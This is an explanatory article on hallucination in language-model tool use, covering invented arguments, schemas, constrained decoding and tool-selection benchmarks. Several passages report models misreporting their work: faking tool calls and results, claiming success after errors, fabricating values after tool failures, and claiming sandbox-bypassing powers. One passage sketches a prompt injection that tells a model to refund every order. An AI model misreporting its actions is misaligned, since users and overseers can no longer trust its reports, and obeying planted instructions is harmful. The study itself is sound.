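# Hallucination in language-model tool use: wrong tools, invented arguments and unplanned sequences of calls

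## How a language model calls a tool, and which parts it writes itself

A large language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it can only produce text. Tool calling, or function calling, connects that text to other software. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The tool may be a search engine, a calculator, a database query or a function that moves money. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs it and returns the result.

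In research on language models, hallucination means fluent output with no basis in fact or in the material the model was given. In a chat, this produces a false sentence, but in tool use the model can put invented content in a request that the harness then acts on.

### One call, step by step

In this invented example, order 88213 at an online shop contains a lamp at 60 dollars, a vase at 60 and a rug at 120, for a total of 240. The customer wants a refund for the lamp. The shop's developers have given a model one tool for this, `issue_refund(order_id, item_id, amount)`. The harness has already given the model the order record, which includes the item codes LAMP-1, VASE-1 and RUG-1.

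1. Code supplies the definition. The harness adds a description of the tool to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input. The description contains the tool's name, a plain-language account of its purpose and a schema, a machine-readable list of the parameters (the named slots), their types and which of them the call must include. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the current developer guide from the maker of the GPT models, definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions ahead of the conversation. Anthropic's *Define tools* prints the equivalent template for the Claude models: a line about the available tools, then the definitions, then the developer's own instructions.

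2. The model writes the request. It can answer in prose or produce a tool call. If it produces a call, it writes the tool's name and an argument, meaning a value, for each parameter it fills. Most interfaces carry this as JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values.

3. Code parses the request and runs it. The interface marks the output as a tool call, the harness looks up the function with that name, and the function receives the arguments.

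4. Code returns the result. The harness turns the function's output into text and appends it to the context. In Anthropic's interface, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, the result travels in a message with the user's role and carries the identifier of the call it answers.

5. The model writes again. It now has the result among its input and produces either a further call, which sends the harness back to step 3, or a reply to the customer.

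Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a tool's schema, description and results, but not its code. It writes everything in step 2 itself, and doing so requires interpretation. Gruppetta (2026), in *3. How can words turn into actions?*, uses the question "Will I need a raincoat in Oxford next Saturday?" The weather tool needs a place and a date, so the model has to choose one of several Oxfords and one of two Saturdays, and the finished request does not mention a raincoat.

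Developers can change which parts of a call the model writes. If the application already knows the order number, OpenAI advises leaving that parameter out of the tool's definition and passing the value in code, so that the model can't get it wrong.

### Three calls that run equally well

For the lamp, the correct call is the top one here. The other two are wrong.

```
issue_refund(order_id="88213", item_id="LAMP-1", amount=60)
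issue_refund(order_id="88213", item_id="LAMP-1", amount=240)
issue_refund(order_id="88213", item_id="VASE-1", amount=60)
```

All three calls name a real tool, use its real parameter names and supply values of the right type. The call for 240 dollars refunds the whole order instead of just the lamp. The record lists 240 dollars as the order total, but nothing supports it as the price of the lamp. The call for the vase is harder to spot because the customer receives the right sum. However, the shop's books now show a refunded vase and a lamp that someone could still claim for. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format, would allow all three calls. To stop the two wrong ones, code must compare the arguments with the order before the refund is issued.

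Programmers rely on deterministic code because it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input and finds the same stored records. The guarantee is real, but it starts at step 3. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write one exchange as three equations, which show where it starts:

(τ, c) = M_call(q, s, T)

z = τ(c)

y = M_resp(q, s, c, z)

Here q is the user's request, s the system prompt, T the set of available tools and M the model. The model selects a tool τ and writes a call c. The tool turns the call into a returned payload z, and the model then writes the response y. The tool produces only z, and it does not receive q. The refund function, for example, receives an item code and an amount, but not the customer's message about a lamp. If the model passes VASE-1, the function will return the same wrong result every time it runs on the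 same records.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a similar error during development of a factory analytics system at Siemens. Someone asked for quality trends at the bonding station. The model called the right tool but entered the station identifier as BOND-1, which did not exist. The correct identifier was S4. The database query was valid but returned zero rows, and the model reported that the bonding station had no recorded failures. The station actually had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week. In a controlled test of 72 tool calls across six industry configurations, the model (Qwen3-32B) made up 43% of the identifiers. The test covered only one model and parameters that accepted any string, so the figure may not apply to other models or to parameters that restrict their values.

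Chethan slightly overstates the contrast in arguing that people can check an invented fact, whereas an invented query parameter silently brings back the wrong data. BOND-1 appears in the log of the call, and comparing it with the list of stations would show that it was invented. But a manager who reads only the summary sees neither the log nor the list.

### From cure to complication

Researchers gave models tools partly to stop them inventing facts. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as searching Wikipedia, whose results it could then use. They labelled 200 attempts at multi-step questions by hand, half from ReAct and half from a version that reasoned without tools. Hallucination accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of those with them. Yet ReAct answered slightly fewer questions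 correctly, 27.4% against 29.4%. Reasoning errors, including trouble deciding what to do next, made up 47% of its failures, against 16% without tools, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) also listed the "tendency to hallucinate facts" among the limitations that tools could ease. Their method let a model insert candidate calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept only those that, together with their results, made the following words easier to predict by at least a set margin. Further training on the surviving examples taught the model which tool to call, when, and with what input. In use, the software paused generation when the model produced an arrow symbol, ran the call, inserted the result and let the model continue. Today's loop is much the same. The training filter, however, measured whether a call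 helped to predict text, so it did not test whether the call matched what a user wanted.

In *Gorilla* (May 2023), Patil, Zhang and colleagues asked models to write calls that load machine-learning models from public collections. They counted a call as a hallucination if it matched nothing in the collection, "invoking an entirely imagined tool", and as an ordinary error if it used a real entry wrongly. GPT-4 hallucinated in 36.55% of cases on one collection, TorchHub, and in 78.65% on another, TensorFlow Hub. It had no documentation to consult, so these rates reflect how well it could recall names, which is harder than picking from a supplied list. A much smaller model that the team had trained for the task hallucinated in 6.98% of cases on TorchHub and 5.40% on TensorFlow Hub.

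The commercial version arrived a few weeks later, on 13 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced two models trained to detect when a request needs a function and to respond with JSON that fits the function's definition. A developer forum post, *Don't trust the output for functions*, quotes a code comment from OpenAI's own programming library, which warns that the model "may hallucinate parameters not defined by your function schema" and tells programmers to validate the arguments before using them.

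Models have improved enormously since then, but the problem remains. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested four recent strong models and found that they selected a wrong or unavailable tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of queries under standard definitions. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one with a different name, the rates rose to between 19.6% and 31.4%.

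### Four places where a model can invent

A tool hallucination is a tool call, or a statement about one, that the available tools, the user's request or the returned data do not support. It can occur in four places, shown here with the refund example.

| Place | What the model writes | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A tool that does not exist or does not fit, or no call where the task needs one | A call to `cancel_order`, which the shop never defined |
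| Argument names | A parameter that the schema does not contain | An extra argument, `reason="damaged"` |
| Argument values | A value that fits the schema but has no support | `amount=240`, or the vase's code |
| Reported results | A value or a success that no tool returned | "Your refund has gone through", after an error |

Researchers define tool hallucination differently, which affects the error rates they report. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, count malformed JSON, missing parameters and needless repeat calls as hallucination. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, exclude both syntax errors and missing parameters. They reason that if a user says "tomorrow" and the model writes "tomorrow" where the schema requires a calendar date, the model has the right information in the wrong form.

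They are stricter about values, and count even a correct guess as a hallucination if the user never supplied the value, explicitly or by implication. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and a Claude model might fill in New York. Under the strict rule, that call is a hallucination even if the user lives there. This is the right rule for anyone auditing such a system, because the call would look exactly the same if the next user lived in Leeds.

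Xu and colleagues' evaluator checks whether a value derives from the user's query. A test based only on the customer's message would mark the correct refund for the broken order as an invention, because the code LAMP-1 came from the shop's record and not from anything the customer typed. Any definition meant for a working system therefore has to count records and earlier results as sources.

The last row of the table covers the reply the model writes after the tool returns its output. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting false statements in such replies, distinguishes answers that contradict the returned data, answers that add unsupported material, and offers of actions that no available tool can perform. It also labels answers that leave out something the user needed, which is a fault in the reply even though the model has invented nothing.

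### Faults in the software, and attacks

If a payment service goes down in the middle of a refund, that is a software fault, like the missing dependencies and broken interfaces that Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) class as tool failures in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. But an error message alone does not prove a software fault. If the model omits a required argument and the function rejects the call, the function has worked correctly and the mistake is in the request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, recommends examining the whole path from the model through the connecting code to the tool, because a failure can start anywhere along it.

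A software fault can also lead a model to hallucinate, and an auditor then has two events to record: the software's fault and the model's false answer. Sethi and colleagues forced a model to call a tool that returned an unusable payload. Under their standard deployment prompt, the model never misrepresented what had happened when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with a redaction mark, 45.3% of responses asserted a value the payload could not support or gave a false reason for withholding it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found confident fabrication in 6% to 26% of runs with a deliberately injected fault.

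An attack differs from a hallucination in where the wrong content comes from. OpenAI warned in its 2023 announcement that untrusted data in a tool's output can instruct a model to take unintended actions. Suppose a product page contains a hidden line telling the model to refund every order in full, and the model then writes `amount=240`. The call is identical to the one in the example, but the value comes from the person who planted the line. Screening web pages for planted instructions would not prevent a hallucinated 240, which the model writes without any such instruction.

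## Defining the tool: what a schema can and cannot rule out

A tool's definition is the developer's first chance to limit what a model can write. The model usually follows the definition's schema, and in a strict mode, the software that generates the tokens enforces it through constrained decoding.

### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks the next token at random in proportion to those probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the software picks a token.

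1. Before the model writes anything, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that separates valid strings from invalid ones.
2. From the text written so far, the software works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid string.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It renormalises: it divides each surviving probability by their total, so that they add up to one again.
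5. It samples a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 2 until the call is complete.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over every u in A, when t is in A

p′(t) = 0 when t is not in A

In the lamp refund, the schema requires the `amount` argument to be a number, and the correct value is 60. The probabilities in this example are invented. To keep the calculation short, each entry is one token, and an opening quotation mark always leads to the text "60".

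| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| opening quotation mark | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| 240 | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| null | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The two remaining tokens had a total probability of 0.40, so the probability of 240 rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Without the constraint, the model would have written the right sum 60% of the time, mostly as text. The refund function would have rejected the text, and the error would have shown up in a log. With the constraint, every call is valid and three in four pay out 240 dollars. A strong current model would put nearly all its probability on 60, so the effect is rarely this large. But masking only removes candidates and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so it adds no information about the order.

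Blocking tokens one at a time can even produce a value to which the model gave almost no probability. In the factory system from the previous section, the model wrote BOND-1 for the bonding station, whose code was S4. Suppose the developer restricts the parameter to S4 and B7, the packing station's code, and the model gives BOND-1 a probability of 80% and S4 20%. If BOND-1 begins with a separate token for the letter B, the mask allows that token because B7 starts with it too. Only the 7 is valid next, so 80% of calls name the packing station. If BOND is a single token, the mask for the same schema removes it at once, and nearly every call correctly names S4.

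vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the guide to an open-source program for running models on one's own servers, recommends describing the expected format in the prompt as well. The model's own preferences then already agree with the schema, and the mask has less to remove.

### What the strict modes guarantee

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) says that the company's earlier JSON mode guaranteed only valid JSON, not a match with a particular schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a stronger current guarantee that the model will not omit a required field or write a value outside an enum (a closed list of permitted values). To get this guarantee, the developer must mark every field as required and forbid additional ones.

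It can be hard to tell from an application's code whether strict mode is on. If a request to OpenAI's newer Responses interface leaves the setting out, OpenAI uses strict mode when the schema can be converted. Otherwise it falls back to best effort, and the response shows `strict: false`. The older Chat Completions interface is non-strict unless the developer asks for strictness. For fine-tuned models, OpenAI turns strict mode off when the model makes several calls in one turn. An auditor should check the setting in the response rather than the code.

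Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that strict mode guarantees that the arguments match the schema and that the tool's name is one the model was given. Its example is a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might write "two" or "2" as text. With strict mode, the grammar makes the value a whole number, but 3 would pass as well as 2, so the guide overstates the guarantee when it says the response will always contain the number 2.

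Both companies list exceptions. A refusal on safety grounds overrides the schema, and a response that reaches its token limit can stop in the middle of the JSON. OpenAI's content filter can also cut a response short. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that a refusal still returns the ordinary success code, so the harness has to check the stop reason. Claude may also return a listed value with different capitalisation, again without an error. A harness that requires an exact match will then fail to recognise a correct choice.

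Strict modes do not support every schema constraint. OpenAI's supports minimum and maximum values for numbers, except on fine-tuned models, but Anthropic's returns an error if a request includes them. A shop that caps refunds at 500 dollars can therefore put the cap in the schema for a GPT model but has to enforce it in the harness for Claude. Anthropic also limits a request to 20 strict tools and rejects the strict setting on its toolsets for operating a computer or a browser.

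With vLLM, enforcement depends on how the application asks for a call. If the application names a function or requires the model to call at least one tool, vLLM applies the schema. If it leaves the choice to the model, the usual setting for an assistant, vLLM applies the schema only when at least one tool is marked strict and the selected parser supports it. An earlier edition of the vLLM guide lists no enforcement under that setting and recommends requiring a call when conformity to the schema matters. However, the model must then call a tool even when it should ask a question instead. For named functions, vLLM guarantees only "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

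### Templates and parsers

Two pieces of software connect the model to the harness, and either can break a call. A chat template converts the conversation and tool definitions into the exact text format used to train the model. A parser finds the tool call in the model's output and converts it into a structured request. Each model family has its own format, so the template and parser must both match the model.

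The vLLM guide lists several mismatches. One template for Mistral's models raises an error because it accepts only nine-digit call identifiers and vLLM generates longer ones. Llama 3 models sometimes write a list as a string. According to the documentation for vLLM's *kimi k3 tool parser*, the model writes text arguments without escaping, so if an argument contains the marker that ends an argument, the parser cannot distinguish it from the real end.

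How a model is served can greatly affect whether its tool calls match their schemas. *K2 Vendor Verifier*, from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, runs the same test against different providers of the company's open models. In its results of 15 November 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, all 1,958 tool calls from Moonshot AI's own service matched their schemas. The rate was 87.22% (1,856 of 2,128) through vLLM and 95.52% through SGLang, both open-source servers. The results don't separate the possible causes, which include templates, parsers, numerical precision and whether a provider constrained the output. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on debugging the related Kimi K2, recommends using versions with updated chat templates. Anyone who measures malformed calls on a self-hosted model should rule out the serving software before attributing them to the model.

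### Wrong forms and wrong values

When strict mode is on and the software around it works, a schema can exclude every error in the left column. For each, the right column shows a related error that the schema still allows.

| The schema can exclude | The schema cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| A tool that does not exist, such as `cancel_order` | An existing tool that does not fit the request |
| An unknown parameter, such as `reason="damaged"` | A known parameter with an unsupported value |
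| The wrong type, such as `amount="sixty"` | The wrong number, such as `amount=240` |
| An item code outside a closed list | The vase's code, which is on the list |
| "Next Saturday" where the tool needs a calendar date | The date of the wrong Saturday |
| An order number with too few digits | Another customer's order number |

The grammar works on the text of the call alone, so catching the errors on the right takes a comparison with live records.

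A schema can also make a model more likely to invent an argument. Suppose a tool that books deliveries requires a calendar date, and a customer asks for a replacement lamp without saying when. Once the model has begun the call and reached the date field, the grammar allows only tokens that can form a date. The model can't write "unknown", and it can't finish the call without the field. It could have asked the customer for a date before starting the call, unless the application required a call. Free-text fields are hardly better, because they accept "unknown" as valid text, and the tool may then search for a customer with that name.

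OpenAI warns that the model always tries to fit the schema and may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. It recommends instructing the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence in such cases. For optional values, it suggests allowing either the field's normal type or null, JSON's marker for "no value". OpenAI's example does this for a temperature unit but lists only F and C as permitted values. Under standard JSON Schema rules, a value must match both the type and the list, so null would fail. A developer who copies the pattern should add null to the list and test that the model can produce it.

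### Tools that accept more than they document

A schema restricts a call only if the tool enforces the same limits. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested what models do when a task needs something that the documented interface does not offer. They designed six tools, each with a short schema that the model received and a longer one listing everything the server would silently accept. The code-running tool, for example, documented only the parameter `code`, but its hidden parameters included switches for network access and for the sandbox that isolates the code from the rest of the machine. A typical task asked the model to run code outside the sandbox.

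The team gave these tasks to 16 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They phrased each task four ways and used two system prompts, which produced 768 responses. Six of these (0.78%) were calls containing a risky undocumented parameter. All six came from Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5, which are small open models.

The text around the calls was much worse. The researchers' classifier found that 65.95% of responses claimed a power the tool did not provide. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B made an ordinary call with only the `code` parameter but wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox, although the server would have run it inside.

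The first system prompt encouraged this by saying that if a task needed an undocumented capability, the model should "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway". The team regards that as typical of production prompts, which seems doubtful. The second prompt forbade undocumented parameters and instructed the model to inform the user if it could not complete the task. Undocumented parameters fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, but that is a drop from about four calls to two, which is too small to mean much. The unsupported claims rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%.

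The second figure may be too high. The classifier searched for phrases such as "outside the sandbox" and passed the matches to another model to judge. For the code-running tool, it flagged every response across all 16 models and both prompts. A refusal to run code outside the sandbox contains the same phrase, so the judge may have counted some refusals as claims, although it agreed well with human labels on a sample of 100. The team ran each configuration once, with no working tools behind the schemas.

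Strict mode would have blocked all six calls, because it forbids parameters outside the documented schema. A server that rejects unknown parameters would have blocked them too, and it does so for every client, whether or not the client uses strict mode. Neither measure controls what the model tells the user.

### Do stricter contracts reduce errors?

Few experiments isolate the effect of the schema. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, kept the tools and tasks fixed and changed how they described the tools. One version used prose and another used JSON Schema. They generated both from the same contract so that neither held more information. A third version added detailed error messages when a call broke the schema. The tasks involved diagnosing software problems, such as finding a fault in logs, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

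| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the contract | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schema reduced malformed calls by almost a third, but unhelpful valid calls more than tripled. Some of that increase comes from how calls are counted, since a call has to be valid before it can count as valid but unhelpful. Malformed and unhelpful calls together rose from 6.32 to 6.75 per run, so the model wasted no fewer steps, but more of them went to valid calls. The detailed error messages did not change any of the averages.

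The study tested one model on eight tasks. The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, is tiny by current standards and solved none of the tasks under any condition. It also saw the schemas only as descriptions, and its calls were checked after it made them. Constrained decoding would probably have removed most of the remaining 3.72 malformed calls, but it cannot ensure that a valid call is useful.

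A second benchmark by the same pair, *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), gave similar results, but it has even less bearing on current models because its agents were scripted programs. Adding a routine that used the schema to repair faulty arguments raised recovery from zero to about 50% on tasks where a tool timed out or its interface changed. Overall success stayed at 25% because none of the programs solved any task that involved a permission failure or a rate limit. When the interface had changed, the repairing programs also broke more of the benchmark's policy rules.

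So the direct evidence is weak, and it doesn't cover strong models with strict mode on. The main argument for strict schemas is that the decoder prevents errors of form by design. Whether the calls become more correct depends on what the developer puts in the schema.

### Choosing the fields

Closed lists of allowed values are the most effective way for a schema to prevent invented identifiers. In the factory system, a list of real stations would have ruled out BOND-1. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values across a schema, which is enough for the stations in a plant but not for a large shop's customers. The harness can work around this limit by building the list for each conversation, for instance from the three items on order 88213. On Anthropic's service, each new list requires a new grammar, which delays the first request. Anthropic also tells developers to keep patients' health information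 out of these lists, because it stores compiled schemas with weaker protection than messages.

A closed list should normally include an option such as null or "none of these". Otherwise, the decoder will replace an item that isn't on the list with one that is. The same applies to any required field whose value the user might not give. If the harness receives a null, it can stop and ask. However, a nullable parameter counts as one with alternative types, and Anthropic allows only 16 of these per request. It says that compiling them takes an especially large amount of computation.

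Optional parameters also let a model leave a value out, but Anthropic limits them to 24 across all strict tools. Each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, so Anthropic suggests making parameters required where possible and having Claude write a sensible default. That works for the number of search results to show, but it is bad advice for a delivery date, because the model must then fill a field that could have stayed empty. It is better to delete optional parameters that nobody needs and allow null for facts that only the user can supply.

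Units belong in the parameter's name or description, because a decoder accepts both 60 and 6000 as valid numbers whether the tool expects dollars or cents. A name like `amount_usd` puts the unit directly before the value the model is about to write, but the decoder does not enforce the unit. Where the unit can vary, a second field with a closed list of units at least makes the choice visible in the log. Closed lists can also prevent contradictions. OpenAI gives the example of a light switch with separate `on` and `off` parameters, which a model could set to true at the same time. A single field with two permitted values avoids that.

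The largest choice is between narrow tools and one general tool. A tool that accepts any database command has a single text parameter, so its schema can guarantee only that the command is text. The schema for a tool that looks up one order can restrict every argument. But an application needs more tools if each one is narrow, and a longer list makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, as a soft limit. It also recommends merging functions that the application always calls in sequence, which shortens the list without making any tool more general. For tools that need free text, OpenAI lets developers supply their own grammar, such as one that accepts only timestamps. OpenAI warns that an overly complicated grammar can lead the model to produce output that has a valid form but the wrong meaning.

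For the refund, a narrow tool could look like this:

```
refund_item(item_id: "LAMP-1" | "VASE-1" | "RUG-1" | null)
```

Code supplies the order number and looks up the price, so the model can no longer refund 240 dollars for a lamp, but it can still refund the vase. A shop that sometimes gives 20 dollars back for a scratch would need to restore the amount field or add a second tool with a low cap.

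## Choosing the tool: wrong, missing and unnecessary calls

Suppose a shop gives a model two refund tools, one for whole items and one for small partial refunds, and a customer writes that the lamp from order 88213 arrived with a scratch. The schemas allow the model to refund the lamp in full, refund part of the price, ask what the customer would prefer, or reply without calling a tool.

### Four selection errors

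| Error | At the shop | What the log of calls contains |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a tool | A call to `cancel_order`, or a reply that claims to have made one | A failed call, or nothing |
| Using a tool that does not fit | A full refund for a scratch | A successful call |
| Answering without a needed tool | "Your refund is on its way", with no refund | Nothing |
| Calling a tool without need | A refund when the customer only asked about the refund policy | A successful call |

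A search of the log for failed calls will find only the call to `cancel_order`. Strict mode would block that call, but not a false claim in the reply. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes earlier Claude models writing out whole tool calls and their results as if a database or a command line had run them, when the tools were not available.

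Answering from memory is harder to detect, because the answer may be good. *LiveMCP-101* (2025), a benchmark for tool-using models, uses the term "overconfident self-solving" for cases where the model recognises what a task requires but answers from its own knowledge. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a model that was given deliberately unreliable tools and asked to compare the programming interfaces of GitHub and GitLab, two services for storing code. The model wrote a detailed comparison without one successful call to the tool for looking them up. It scored 4.4 out of 10 for the task and 0.8 for its use of tools. A reader could not tell which parts of the comparison had gone out of date since the model was trained.

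An unnecessary call to a tool that only reads data mostly wastes resources, but an unnecessary refund loses money. Training can encourage unnecessary calls. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its attempts, often rewards only the final outcome, so an unnecessary search does not reduce the reward. It is also hard to tell which calls were unnecessary without knowing what the model could have done alone, so *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) measures how far the gains from tools overlap with problems the model can already solve by reasoning.

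*ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early diagnosis of these errors. It used 700 hand-annotated samples to test whether a model could recognise that a task was impossible with the tools supplied, plan a solution, and work out what was missing. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 45.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 37.0. Models erred mainly by misjudging whether the task was solvable, and larger models did not reliably do better. Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o are long out of date, but later benchmarks still test the same judgement.

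### The Reasoning Trap

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to reason makes it worse at noticing that a tool is missing. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, uses 296 tools from an earlier safety benchmark. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and human reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from general knowledge.

- In the no-tool test, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools at all.
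- In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

In both tests, the correct response is that the model lacks the tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses, and the hallucination rate is the share it marked as wrong. One request was for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, using a tool called `get_restaurant_address`. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

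The team then trained this model on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that each require the model to combine the tools supplied. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several attempts at the same task and gives each a reward r. It then compares each reward with the group's average r̄:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Two runs used the same data, reward and settings, except that the model had to write out its reasoning before acting in one (think-then-act) and called tools directly in the other.

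| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No-tool test | Distractor test | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After direct training | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After think-then-act training | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The think-then-act model's score on a separate tool-calling benchmark also rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its scores on two instruction-following tests each fell by less than three points. So it had become better at calling tools but far worse at recognising when it had none to call. Training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools, also raised both hallucination rates.

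Yin and colleagues tested whether this went beyond their own training runs by comparing eight existing models with versions that reason more. Some of these versions had learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model, some were separately trained "thinking" models, and two had a thinking mode that the researchers could switch on and off.

| Model | Version that reasons more | No-tool test | Distractor test |
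|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking version | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Thinking version | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
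| DeepSeek 671B | R1 instead of V3 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Thinking version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The researchers tried two remedies on the think-then-act model. Instructing it to use only tools that had been explicitly provided barely helped: the no-tool rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5% and the distractor rate from 100% to 98.9%. The second remedy, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. The pairs favoured acknowledging that a tool was missing over faking a call, and using an available tool over refusing. This reduced the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate to 71.4%, but the reward on SynTool fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

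### Is reasoning to blame?

Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", which is a stronger claim than their experiments support. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which argues that models should learn to abstain when they lack what they need, repeats the claim as a trade-off with no known resolution.

The 90.2% is not the rate at which the model invented tools, partly because the judge had to count other responses too. Its instructions treat any direct answer to the request as a hallucination, even if the model never mentions a tool. That is reasonable for a restaurant's address, which the model would almost certainly be making up, but it puts guessing in the same category as pretending to have made a call. The judge also had to mark a response as wrong if the model tried to create a suitable tool, which could include offering the user a short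 program.

The distractor test's system prompt told models to "conduct function calling to get the information or perform the actions if needed", although the only function available was irrelevant. Some of the failures may come from following that instruction. Reasoning models also received a slightly different prompt, which told them to think first. The no-tool test gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same neutral prompt for every model.

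On that cleaner test, small models show the largest effects. The rate for Qwen3-32B rose from 5.1% to 8.8%, or from about 15 to 26 of 296 responses. That difference alone could be chance, but the rate rose for all eight models on both tests, so reasoning probably has some effect. The size of that effect ranges from about one percentage point to almost 40.

The two training runs differed in how much the model learned as well as in the thinking step, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Direct training raised the SynTool reward by 0.06, and think-then-act training raised it by 0.23. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the no-tool hallucination rate rose by 1.1 points in the direct run and 2.4 points in the think-then-act run, so thinking still looks worse after this crude adjustment. It would be better to compare versions of the two models with equal reward, which should be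 possible because the team saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps.

Another possible cause is that the training set never rewards refusal. Every SynTool task is solvable with the tools supplied, and every GSM8K problem has an answer. An honest refusal solves nothing, so whenever another attempt in the group succeeds, the refusal gets a negative A and becomes less likely. If so, the thinking step speeds up the damage by helping the model learn faster. Researchers could test this by adding impossible tasks to the same training run and rewarding the model for declining them. The preference training came later and was a single attempt on one badly affected model, so it can't establish that every remedy has a drawback. Xu and colleagues' Relign, for example, gives the model other options, such as asking for clarification or changing tools.

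Yin and colleagues attribute the hallucination to changes in the model's internal activity. They compared this activity before and after the maths training on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer of the network for maths problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests, which they interpret as collateral damage. Their appendix reports a different pattern for the think-then-act model, which hallucinated far more than the original. Its similarity fell about equally for tool tasks and maths problems, to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the first few layers. If damage specific to tools caused the hallucination, this model should show that damage most clearly.

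### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models vary widely in how often they hallucinate when a tool is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that required unavailable tools, such as running code or querying a database. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided hallucination on 35.1% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 on 26.0% and Claude Mythos Preview on 84.8%. Mythos Preview typically explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs.

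Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models available when it came out, but it still invented something on about three-quarters of the prompts. Mythos Preview, a more capable model, did so on about 15%, so a model can become more capable and more honest about its tools at the same time.

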